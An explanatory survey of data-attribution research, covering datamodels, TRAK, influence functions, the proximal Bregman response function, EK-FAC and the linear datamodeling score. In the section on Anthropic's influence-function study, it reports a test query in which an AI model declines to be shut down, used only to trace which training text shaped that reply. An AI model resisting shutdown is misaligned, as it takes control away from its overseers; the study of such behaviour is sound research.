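# Datamodels and TRAK: how data-attribution researchers received the work of Logan Engstrom and colleagues

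## Datamodels and TRAK: attribution as predicting the result of retraining

Data attribution traces a model's behavior back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method takes a query, which is the test example or model output someone wants to explain, and scores every training example by its effect on that output. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, the scores should identify the training images that led to the mistake. Researchers use these scores to explain predictions, find poisoned or mislabeled data, and decide what to train on.

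Much of the argument in this field is about what "effect" should mean. In 2022 and 2023, researchers in Aleksander Madry's lab at MIT proposed a practical definition, under which good scores let one predict what the model would output after training on different data. Andrew Ilyas, Sung Min Park, Logan Engstrom, Guillaume Leclerc and Madry wrote *Datamodels* (2022), with the first three sharing equal credit. Park, Kristian Georgiev, Ilyas, Leclerc and Madry wrote *TRAK* (2023). Engstrom is therefore an author of the framework but not of the better-known method that grew out of it. The view the papers share later got the name "predictive data attribution" in the ICML tutorial *Data Attribution at Scale*.

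### Leave-one-out retraining and the influence function

The most direct counterfactual is leave-one-out retraining: train again without one example and measure how the output changes. For a training set of 50,000 images that means 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, revived a shortcut from robust statistics. Instead of removing an example $z$, they give it a tiny amount $\epsilon$ of extra weight in the training loss and work out how fast the model's output starts to move. If $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on example $z$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat\theta$ are the parameters that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples, then the effect on the loss at a query $q$ is

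$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = -\, g_q^\top \, H^{-1} \, g_z .$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient $g_z$, which is the gradient of $L(z,\theta)$ at $\hat\theta$, points in the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on $z$ fastest. Extra weight on $z$ pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves around $\hat\theta$. Its inverse converts the push into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. The query gradient $g_q$, which is the gradient of the loss on $q$ at $\hat\theta$, converts that parameter change into a change in the loss on $q$. Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the loss on $q$ after leave-one-out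 retraining is $-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathcal{I}(z, q)$.

The derivation assumes a twice-differentiable, strictly convex loss and a model that has reached the minimum. Logistic regression meets these assumptions. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and picked a test digit that it misclassified. They then removed the 500 most influential training digits one at a time, retraining the model after each removal. Predicted and actual changes matched closely. Neural networks violate the convexity assumption, and their training usually stops short of a minimum. Koh and Liang also reported agreement for a convolutional network, but after removing each example they continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps, which is a less demanding test than retraining from scratch.

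The Hessian is also a practical obstacle because, for a network with $p$ parameters, it has $p^2$ entries and takes on the order of $p^3$ operations to invert. Koh and Liang avoid computing the full matrix by using sampled training examples to estimate the product of its inverse and the query gradient.

### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues do without derivatives and treat the whole of training as a black box. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a network's output on one query from a list of which training examples went in. To build one, they draw a random subset $S_i$ of the training set, train a network from scratch on it, and record the output $y_i$ on the query. They do this $m$ times. Each run yields a pair: the output, and a vector $v_i$ with a 1 for every example in the subset and a 0 for every example left out. A linear regression on these pairs then finds the vector $w$,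 with one weight per training example, that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\big(y_i - w \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j| .$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero, reflecting the expectation that a given prediction depends on few training examples. The weights are the attribution scores, and the forecast for any subset is the sum of its members' weights plus a constant.

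Ilyas and colleagues use the margin as the output to predict, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other. Whether the network is right or wrong on an image is a poor choice of output, because for over 30% of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, either every model was right or every model was wrong.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ResNet-9, a small image network. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, each in about 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, and more on subsets of 10%, 20% and 75%. Including those for a second dataset, of satellite images, they trained about four million networks. They could reuse the same networks for every query, so they were able to fit a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images and each of the 50,000 training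 images.

On held-out subsets, the predicted and actual margins correlated at more than 0.99. The correlation is this high partly because it pools all test images, and some images are easy for every network whatever the subset. The actual margins were also averaged over 100 networks per subset, which removes most of the variation caused only by random initialization and data order. For individual images, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome averaged 0.32 for datamodels fitted on 100,000 networks. Still, plots for three random images, again with 100 networks per subset, show a clear linear relation.

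Predicting the effect of deliberate removals is a harder test, because datamodels are not fitted to them. Ilyas and colleagues deleted groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, retrained 20 times per group and compared the change in margin with the datamodel's prediction. The correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.96, again pooled. They also looked for the smallest deletion that would make networks misclassify a given test image. For a fifth of test images, removing 40 training images chosen by datamodel weight was enough. The best of the rival methods, which included influence functions, required removing more than 600.

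A datamodel describes how a training procedure behaves on average across random runs, not how one particular trained network behaves. Its drawback is that estimating it requires training many models, and few laboratories would train a large model even a hundred times to explain its behavior.

### How TRAK works

Like datamodels, TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) aims to predict the result of retraining, but it uses only a handful of trained models. To do this, Park and colleagues replace the network with logistic regression, for which the effect of removing an example is already known.

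TRAK first linearizes the model. Near the final parameters $\theta^\star$, the output $f(z;\theta)$ is roughly a constant plus the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)$ times the change in parameters. For a classifier, TRAK defines the output as $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The usual training loss then becomes the loss of a binary logistic regression, even with a thousand classes, and each example's gradient serves as its input features.

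Those features are as numerous as the network's parameters, so Park and colleagues compress them by multiplying every gradient by a random matrix $\mathbf{P}$ with only $k$ columns, to get a short vector $\phi(z) = \mathbf{P}^\top \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)$. Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed that random projections of this kind approximately preserve inner products between vectors, and the regression depends on the gradients mainly through these inner products. On CIFAR-10 they used $k = 20{,}000$.

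For logistic regression there is a formula from 1981 for the effect of deleting example $i$: start at the optimum, drop the example, and take a single step of Newton's method toward the new optimum. The output on an input $x$ changes by about

$$\frac{(1-p_i)\; x^\top A\, x_i}{1 - p_i(1-p_i)\; x_i^\top A\, x_i},$$

where $A$ is the inverse of the matrix $X^\top R X$, the rows of $X$ are the training inputs, $p_i$ is the model's probability for the correct label of example $i$, and $R$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$. Park and colleagues put the projected gradients in place of the inputs. They also drop the denominator and $R$: the denominator made no difference in their tests, and $R$ made the results worse.

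The last major step is ensembling. Two networks trained on the same data can behave differently on a query, and no training example explains that difference. So Park and colleagues train $M$ networks, each on a random subset, and average. The final score of training example $z_i$ is

$$\tau_{\text{TRAK}}(z)_i = \mathcal{T}_{\lambda}\Big[\operatorname{avg}_m\big(\phi_m(z)^\top K_m^{-1}\, \phi_m(z_i)\big)\cdot \operatorname{avg}_m\big(1-p_{i,m}\big)\Big].$$

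Here $\operatorname{avg}_m$ is the average over the $M$ networks, and $\phi_m$ gives an example's projected gradient under network $m$. The matrix $K_m$ is $\Phi_m^\top \Phi_m$, where $\Phi_m$ stacks the projected gradients of all training examples. The last factor uses $p_{i,m}$, the probability that network $m$ assigns to the correct label of example $i$, so examples that the networks already classify correctly with confidence get little weight. The function $\mathcal{T}_\lambda$ shrinks every score toward zero by $\lambda$ and sets the small ones to zero. It helped on the tasks with many classes and is optional elsewhere.

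TRAK's formula is similar in structure to the influence function, since both combine a query gradient, an inverse curvature matrix and a training gradient. Park and colleagues note that a standard approximation of the Hessian, the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, also leads to their single-model formula. TRAK differs in the approximations it uses and in the test its designers had in mind.

### The linear datamodeling score

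That test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Take $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction of it. For a query $z$, let $f(z; S_j)$ be the output after training on $S_j$, and let the method's forecast be the sum of its scores over the subset's members. Then

$$\text{LDS}(\tau, z) = \rho\Big(\{f(z; S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau(z)_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

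where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores their scale. A perfect ordering gets 1 and an uninformative one about 0. Adding up scores may look like a restriction in favor of datamodels, but influence functions are first-order approximations and so imply the same sum.

For example, suppose four training examples, a, b, c and d, have attribution scores 4, 1, 0 and −2, and the subsets are the six possible pairs.

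| Pair | Predicted (sum of scores) | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 5 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| ac | 4 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |
| ad | 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 3 |
| bc | 1 | 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| bd | −1 | 0.2 | 5 | 6 |
| cd | −2 | 0.4 | 6 | 5 |

Four pairs are off by one rank each, so the squared differences add up to 4, and $\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times (36-1)} = 0.886$. The predictions run from −2 to 5 while the outputs run from 0.2 to 2.3, but this difference in range doesn't lower $\rho$.

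In their own experiments, Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 random halves of the training set and averaged the five outputs for each half to reduce training noise. They reported the mean linear datamodeling score (LDS) over 2,000 queries.

They prefer the LDS to the tests then in use, and most of their reasons are easy to accept. Judging the top-ranked training examples by eye is subjective, and two pictures can look alike without one having much influence on the network's output for the other. Accuracy against leave-one-out retraining is objective, but measuring it requires at least one training run per example, and more where training noise hides a single example's effect. The LDS needs a few hundred runs in total. Finding mislabeled data is useful, but a method's success at it can depend on the details of the task, which makes comparisons across settings unreliable.

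An experiment with a language model gives their argument some support. The task was to find the training passages that state facts a small mT5 model had learned in fine-tuning. BM25, an ordinary keyword-search formula, did far better than TRAK, scoring 0.77 against 0.42 on a measure of how high the right passages rank. Park and colleagues then deleted passages and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on 50 facts fell by 34% when they deleted TRAK's choices for those facts, by 10% when they deleted BM25's, and by 12% when they deleted the passages that actually state the facts. The passages that state the facts were fewer (about 10,800, against 17,900 for TRAK), but BM25's set was slightly larger than TRAK's. Only retraining can show whether a passage that states a fact is also the reason the model learned it.

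### The 2023 comparison

Park and colleagues report that TRAK takes 100 to 1,000 times less computing time than datamodels for comparable accuracy. The table gives the LDS for three of their four tasks, with computing time on one A100 GPU in brackets. In QNLI, a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. TracIn, the fourth method, adds up the overlap between query and training gradients at several points during training and uses no Hessian.

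| Task and network | TRAK | Datamodels | Influence functions | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.271 (20 min) | 0.199 (2,500 min) | 0.037 (20,000 min) | 0.056 (60 min) |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.416 (640 min) | 0.344 (176,000 min) | 0.114 (18,000 min) | 0.077 (284 min) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.188 (2,920 min) | 0.145 (525,000 min) | 0.037 (over 100,000 min) | 0.008 (76 min) |

In these rows, TRAK scores higher than datamodels with 125 to 275 times less computation. Datamodels can overtake it, but only with even more training runs. TRAK also scores much higher than the gradient-based methods in every setting. Some of that margin reflects the choice of metric, since Park and colleagues designed TRAK to do well on the LDS and used the LDS to tune the threshold $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10.

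Ablations in the TRAK paper show that the method's LDS depends heavily on the inverse matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ and on ensembling. On a version of CIFAR-10 with only cats and dogs, removing the matrix cut the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056, about TracIn's level. Ensembling mattered nearly as much, since a single network scored 0.096 on the same data.

The influence-function column warrants the most caution. Park and colleagues computed those scores from the network's last layer alone, as Koh and Liang had done, because with more layers, inverting the curvature matrix either diverged or ran out of memory. When they also restricted TRAK to the last layer, with 100 networks, its LDS fell from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI. Influence functions scored 0.19 on QNLI in that comparison, so the two methods were practically tied there when both used only the last layer. Most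 of TRAK's lead over influence functions thus seems to come from using the whole network's gradients, which random projection made practical. The comparison also predates the use of EK-FAC, an approximation of the curvature matrix that makes influence functions practical for large models.

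## Influence functions: the case that they answer a different question

The low scores for influence functions in that comparison fit a reputation they already had. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and found that the agreement generally got worse as networks got deeper. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

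The correlation also depended on training settings. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, it was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. The network was small enough for the researchers to compute the Hessian exactly, so approximation error cannot explain the drop.

Their measure of the actual effect also had weaknesses. Like Koh and Liang, they mostly removed an example and continued training from the finished weights for a fraction of the original steps. On ImageNet, they found that two more epochs of training with nothing removed changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of deleting one image out of 1.2 million. They suggested measuring the influence of groups of examples instead, as the LDS later did.

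### Five sources of mismatch

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) responds to Basu and colleagues. It accepts that influence functions predict the results of retraining poorly, but disputes the conclusion that the estimates are simply wrong. The paper does not cite datamodels and came out before TRAK, but it is relevant to both because it challenges the use of retraining as the standard of accuracy.

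"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" goes from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps. Each step changes one thing, and the paper measures how much that changes the network's outputs.

The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained weights. A large network has many sets of weights that fit its data about equally well, and where training ends depends on where it starts. Retraining from scratch can end far from the existing weights, while an influence function describes only the region near them.

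The proximity gap comes from damping. A network's Hessian often has no usable inverse, so practitioners add a small number $\lambda$ to its diagonal. This has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights.

The non-convergence gap arises because training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. If someone removes an example and continues training, much of the change in the model comes from the extra training rather than the removal.

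Linearization error comes from extrapolating along a straight line when the true response is curved. Solver error comes from approximating the inverse matrix, here with LiSSA, the sampling method that Koh and Liang used.

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, for each network. The table gives the average size of each component for some of their models, measured as the distance between outputs on the training data.

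| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

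The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps make up nearly all of the mismatch in the neural networks, and in AlexNet the warm start alone makes up almost all of it. Bae and colleagues call these three "gaps" because each separates two questions about the training data. Only the linearization and solver components are errors in the calculation. They are small except in the transformer, and even there they are at most about a tenth the size of the larger gaps.

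### The proximal Bregman response function

If influence functions don't predict retraining, what do they predict? Bae and colleagues' answer is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the weights that result from changing the weight of example $z$ by $\epsilon$ while holding the model close to its current state:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;+\; \epsilon\,L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

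Here $\theta^s$ are the weights at which training actually stopped, and $h(\theta,x_i)$ is the network's output on training input $x_i$.

The first term takes the place of the usual training loss and penalizes changes in the network's predictions. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output $y$ is from the old output $y^s$:

$$D_i(y,y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y-y^s),$$

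where $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss of output $y$ on example $i$. For the squared error $\tfrac12(y-t_i)^2$, this works out to $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$. The true label $t_i$ drops out, and the network's own earlier prediction becomes the target.

The second term changes the weight of $z$, and setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes $z$. The third term keeps the parameters near $\theta^s$, and its strength $\lambda$ is the damping.

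When $\epsilon$ is zero, $\theta^s$ minimizes the whole expression, even if training stopped early. Any movement away from $\theta^s$ therefore comes from reweighting $z$. The rate of that movement at $\epsilon=0$ is $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z$, where $G$ is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix. This is the damped influence function that people compute in practice.

Bae and colleagues then compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with the actual change under each procedure. These are the rank correlations on MNIST:

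| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With so few deletions per network, the individual figures are rough. The correlations with retraining are also lower than many of those Basu and colleagues reported, perhaps because they tested the training examples that influence functions ranked highest. Randomly chosen examples tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to detect.

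The agreement with the PBRF is not very surprising, because Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF so that its first-order approximation would be the influence function. The last column therefore confirms that the linearization and solver errors are small, but it doesn't show why the PBRF matters.

A supplementary experiment is more persuasive because it uses ordinary training. Bae and colleagues continued training from the finished weights twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the results, which cancels much of the effect of the extra training. The rank correlation with influence estimates rose from −0.14 to 0.53 on MNIST, and to between 0.52 and 0.75 on three other small datasets. So influence functions partly predict how leaving out an example affects ordinary training, as long as that training starts from the existing model.

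### When the PBRF is the right question

Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabeled data, don't depend on the exact result of retraining. They assigned random labels to 10% of the examples in a subset of MNIST, then ranked every example by how much removing it would affect its own loss. Inspecting the top 20% of the PBRF's ranking turned up over 80% of the bad labels, and influence functions helped in a similar way. However, they compared these results only with inspecting examples at random, which is easy to beat.

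The PBRF also suits someone who has a finished model and wants to adjust it slightly. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) show how quickly predictions about such adjustments stop being accurate. They prove an upper bound on how far two training runs can diverge after a small change to the loss, and the bound grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. They also measured exponential divergence in BERT, a language model, and in a ResNet.

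They also slightly reduced the weight of single examples, continued training with the data order fixed, and compared predicted and actual changes in test loss as training went on. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily.

A few fine-tuning steps can be enough to correct a model's error. When BERT got a test sentence wrong, Schioppa and colleagues relabeled the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. This fixed far more errors than relabeling random examples did. With the ResNet, the success rate improved by only 2%.

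Anyone deciding what to put in a training set, or asking whether a model would have behaved the same way without a particular source, needs to know what retraining would do. The PBRF can't answer that, because it keeps the model close to weights that the source helped to produce. Bae and colleagues' objection that retraining mixes in the effect of longer training doesn't apply to datamodels or the LDS, which compare complete runs of the same training procedure. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, even the networks retrained from scratch trained for 50% more epochs than the original.

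Influence functions may still be useful for predicting retraining. Their failure on single examples may not carry over to large groups, whose effects are easier to distinguish from training noise. Bae and colleagues found that linearization error rises sharply as more data is removed, which suggests that groups should be harder. But TRAK is close in form to an influence function, and its LDS values were clearly positive.

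### EK-FAC and Anthropic's study of language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto adopted the PBRF as their target and applied influence functions to four pretrained language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Previous work had stopped at about 300 million parameters.

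The main obstacle was computing the product of the inverse curvature matrix and the query gradient. LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations to do this, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and has to start again for every query. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a technique from optimization research, replaces the curvature matrix $G$ with an approximation that is easy to invert.

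EK-FAC first ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. A layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs has $MP$ weights. The gradient for those weights is a product of two vectors, the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its outputs. If $a$ and $s$ are statistically independent, the block equals $A \otimes S$, the Kronecker product of two small matrices, where $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ and $S$ is the average of $ss^\top$. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so inverting $A$ and $S$ is enough. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block has 16 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 17 million.

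That much is the older method K-FAC. Since $a$ and $s$ are not really independent, EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ but estimates the eigenvalues afresh:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx (Q_A \otimes Q_S)\,\Lambda\,(Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top .$$

The columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ are the eigenvectors, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with one entry per weight, each giving the average squared gradient in the corresponding direction. Damping adds $\lambda$ to each entry, so inverting the matrix only requires dividing by these entries. Fitting the approximation takes a lot of compute but happens only once per model, and each new query then needs only a few matrix multiplications.

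Computing a training gradient for every sequence in the corpus would still take as much computation as pretraining the model. For some queries, Grosse and colleagues therefore used keyword matching to preselect 10,000 sequences. For others, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and shared each training gradient among many queries. They also left out the attention layers and computed influence only through the MLP layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights.

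Grosse and colleagues validated their estimates against the PBRF alone. On small regression and image datasets and on the 810-million-parameter language model, they computed the correlation between the PBRF and three estimates: EK-FAC, LiSSA and a plain dot product of gradients, which uses no curvature matrix. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries, and beat the dot product on every task. The paper doesn't compare EK-FAC with TRAK, report the LDS or retrain models. It cites datamodels, which they set aside as too compute-intensive to scale, but not TRAK, which had appeared a few months earlier. They also say they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training effects they ultimately want to understand.

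Their best-known finding is that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence came from a science-fiction story in which the computer Hal asks the crew to stay.

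They also found that a training sequence had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. With the order reversed, its influence fell to nearly zero.

Much of this evidence consists of top-ranked sequences that look relevant, partly because of how they were selected. Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences whose influence came from a few tokens often seemed irrelevant, so they left such sequences out of the main examples. They say they don't know whether these are errors or real influences. The full lists in their appendix contain some odd entries. For the smallest model, a passage about festivals in Azerbaijan was among the most influential sequences for a binary-search program.

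### Do the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested relevance more systematically in *Under the Influence*. They cite discouraging results from earlier studies of whether influence methods find the passages that state a fact. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found that the keyword-search formula BM25 did this better than TracIn, and Chang and colleagues (2025) found that it also beat TrackStar, a newer influence method. Ruis and colleagues (2025), using EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, found supporting documents among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

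These results are hard to interpret because, as Park and colleagues' mT5 experiment suggested, a model may not have learned a fact from the passages that state it. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore checked where the knowledge came from by retraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical phenomenon or mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then counted how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences were among those removed.

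Removing the sentences lowered accuracy more on grammar than on facts. At 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on negative polarity items (words like "anymore" that need a negation) fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%, and 52 facts passed the test. Another 261 facts came from a second model, trained on Wikipedia.

They compared three methods: GradSim, which uses gradient similarity without a curvature matrix; TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients much as TRAK does; and K-FAC. They left out the eigenvalue correction because it had not clearly helped. To isolate the phenomenon, they ranked sentences by how much more each one influenced a correct test sentence, such as "There are few cars", than a minimally altered wrong one, such as "There are all cars".

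The share of the top ten that contained the target varied widely:

- For quantifiers after "there are", it reached 86%.
- For negative polarity items and for word order in "which" questions, it reached 51%.
- For reflexives such as "himself", it reached 30%.
- For facts, it reached 35% in the main model and 26% in the Wikipedia model.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25 got a perfect score on reflexives, where the correct and incorrect sentences differ in a single keyword. It tied with the best influence method on "which" questions and scored lower elsewhere.

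Many of the other top-ranked sentences were less closely related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame this on scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text more weight.

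A high rank is therefore decent evidence that a training sentence is related to an output, but much weaker evidence that it contains what the model learned. The usual ranking, without a wrong sentence for contrast, was not enough for reflexives and negative polarity items, and in practice people rarely have a wrong sentence to use. The models were small and each was trained with a single random seed, so the percentages may not hold for models the size of Anthropic's. Sindlinger and colleagues also didn't retrain the models without the loosely related sentences, so it is still unknown whether the models needed them.

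## The linear datamodeling score as the common test, and its weaknesses

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC only against the PBRF. Most of the field, including Grosse's group, has since settled on retraining as the test and the LDS as the way to score it. In 2024, Bae, Grosse and others used the LDS to evaluate SOURCE, a method that approximately traces influence back through the steps of training. In November 2026, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse called the LDS a standard metric in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* and worked out how to measure it with less computation.

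*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) calls the linear datamodeling score a standard approach, and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls it widely accepted. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) calls it the most widely used benchmark in the field but rejects it for its own task, which is tracing concepts in generated images to training images.

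Researchers have also applied the score beyond classifiers. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, use the model's training loss on a generated image as the output to predict. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports LDS results from 100 training subsets for image classifiers and 64 for diffusion models. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, adapted the test to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Removing one experience changes what the program experiences next, so they let each retrained program collect new data. In two simulated movement tasks, their method scored 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. However, the retraining covered only two rounds of learning.

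In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present an open-source attribution library with a command that computes the LDS from hundreds of retrained models. They used the command to check their own versions of four methods on the small language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's 2025 method, scored 0.98, compared with 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar.

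### Training noise and small samples

Even when researchers average several retrainings per subset, often five, some training noise remains and lowers the measured score. Vary and colleagues show by how much. They split each output into a signal, which is the average over all possible training runs on that subset, and noise. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the signal across subsets. Averaging $R$ retrainings divides the noise variance by $R$. The remaining noise has no connection to the attribution scores, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged. It does spread the outputs out more, and a correlation divides by that spread. The result is

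$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}} .$$

The formula is for Pearson's correlation and the LDS uses Spearman's, but the two differed by at most about 0.02 in the 220 settings they compared. The table shows how a true correlation of 0.50 would appear at the median noise ratio they found for each task.

| Task and network | $\lambda$ | 1 retraining | 5 retrainings | 20 retrainings |
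|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, even a perfect prediction of the signal would get a linear datamodeling score of only 0.77 with five retrainings. BERT and GPT-2 are much less noisy, probably because every run starts from the same pretrained weights.

This makes it risky to compare LDS values across tasks. Using the median ratios to correct TRAK's scores from the 2023 comparison raises them from 0.271 to roughly 0.35 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.416 to 0.42 on QNLI, so noise may account for about half of the gap between the two tasks. Rankings of methods within a task are safer, since for any one query the noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor. An average over queries could still favor a method that does well on the less noisy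 ones, but this should matter only when two methods are close.

The same method can get very different scores on the same kind of task. For EK-FAC with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, Vary and colleagues measured 0.464, compared with 0.257 in the Bergson paper. Vary and colleagues averaged the attribution scores over ten models and the outputs over five retrainings per subset, and the two teams trained with different batch sizes.

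Vary and colleagues' correction for noise needs at least two retrainings per subset. They estimate the noise variance from the differences between runs on the same subset, divide it by $R$, and subtract the result from the variance of the averaged outputs. This leaves the variance of the signal, which they use to compute the correlation. Without the correction, researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between more runs per subset, which reduces the noise, and more subsets, which makes the correlation more precise. The best error bound Vary and colleagues derive without the correction shrinks with the cube root of the number of retrainings, so halving it takes eight times as many. With the correction, the bound shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many. In their experiments, two retrainings per subset were enough to estimate the usual five-retraining LDS, and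 matched its accuracy with two to five times fewer retrainings in total.

Using few subsets introduces a separate bias. Spearman's correlation computed on $M$ subsets differs on average by $3(\tau-\rho)/(M+1)$ from $\rho$, its value over all possible subsets. Here $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of subsets the method puts in the right order. Because $\tau$ is usually closer to zero than $\rho$, the measured score is usually too low. If $\rho$ is 0.48 and $\tau$ is 0.33, the bias is −0.09 with four subsets but less than 0.005 in magnitude with 100.

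A formula from 1948 removes this bias. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it. With four subsets the error was only 3.2%, though Vary and colleagues reached that figure by averaging 40 retrainings for each subset and then averaging the score over 2,000 queries.

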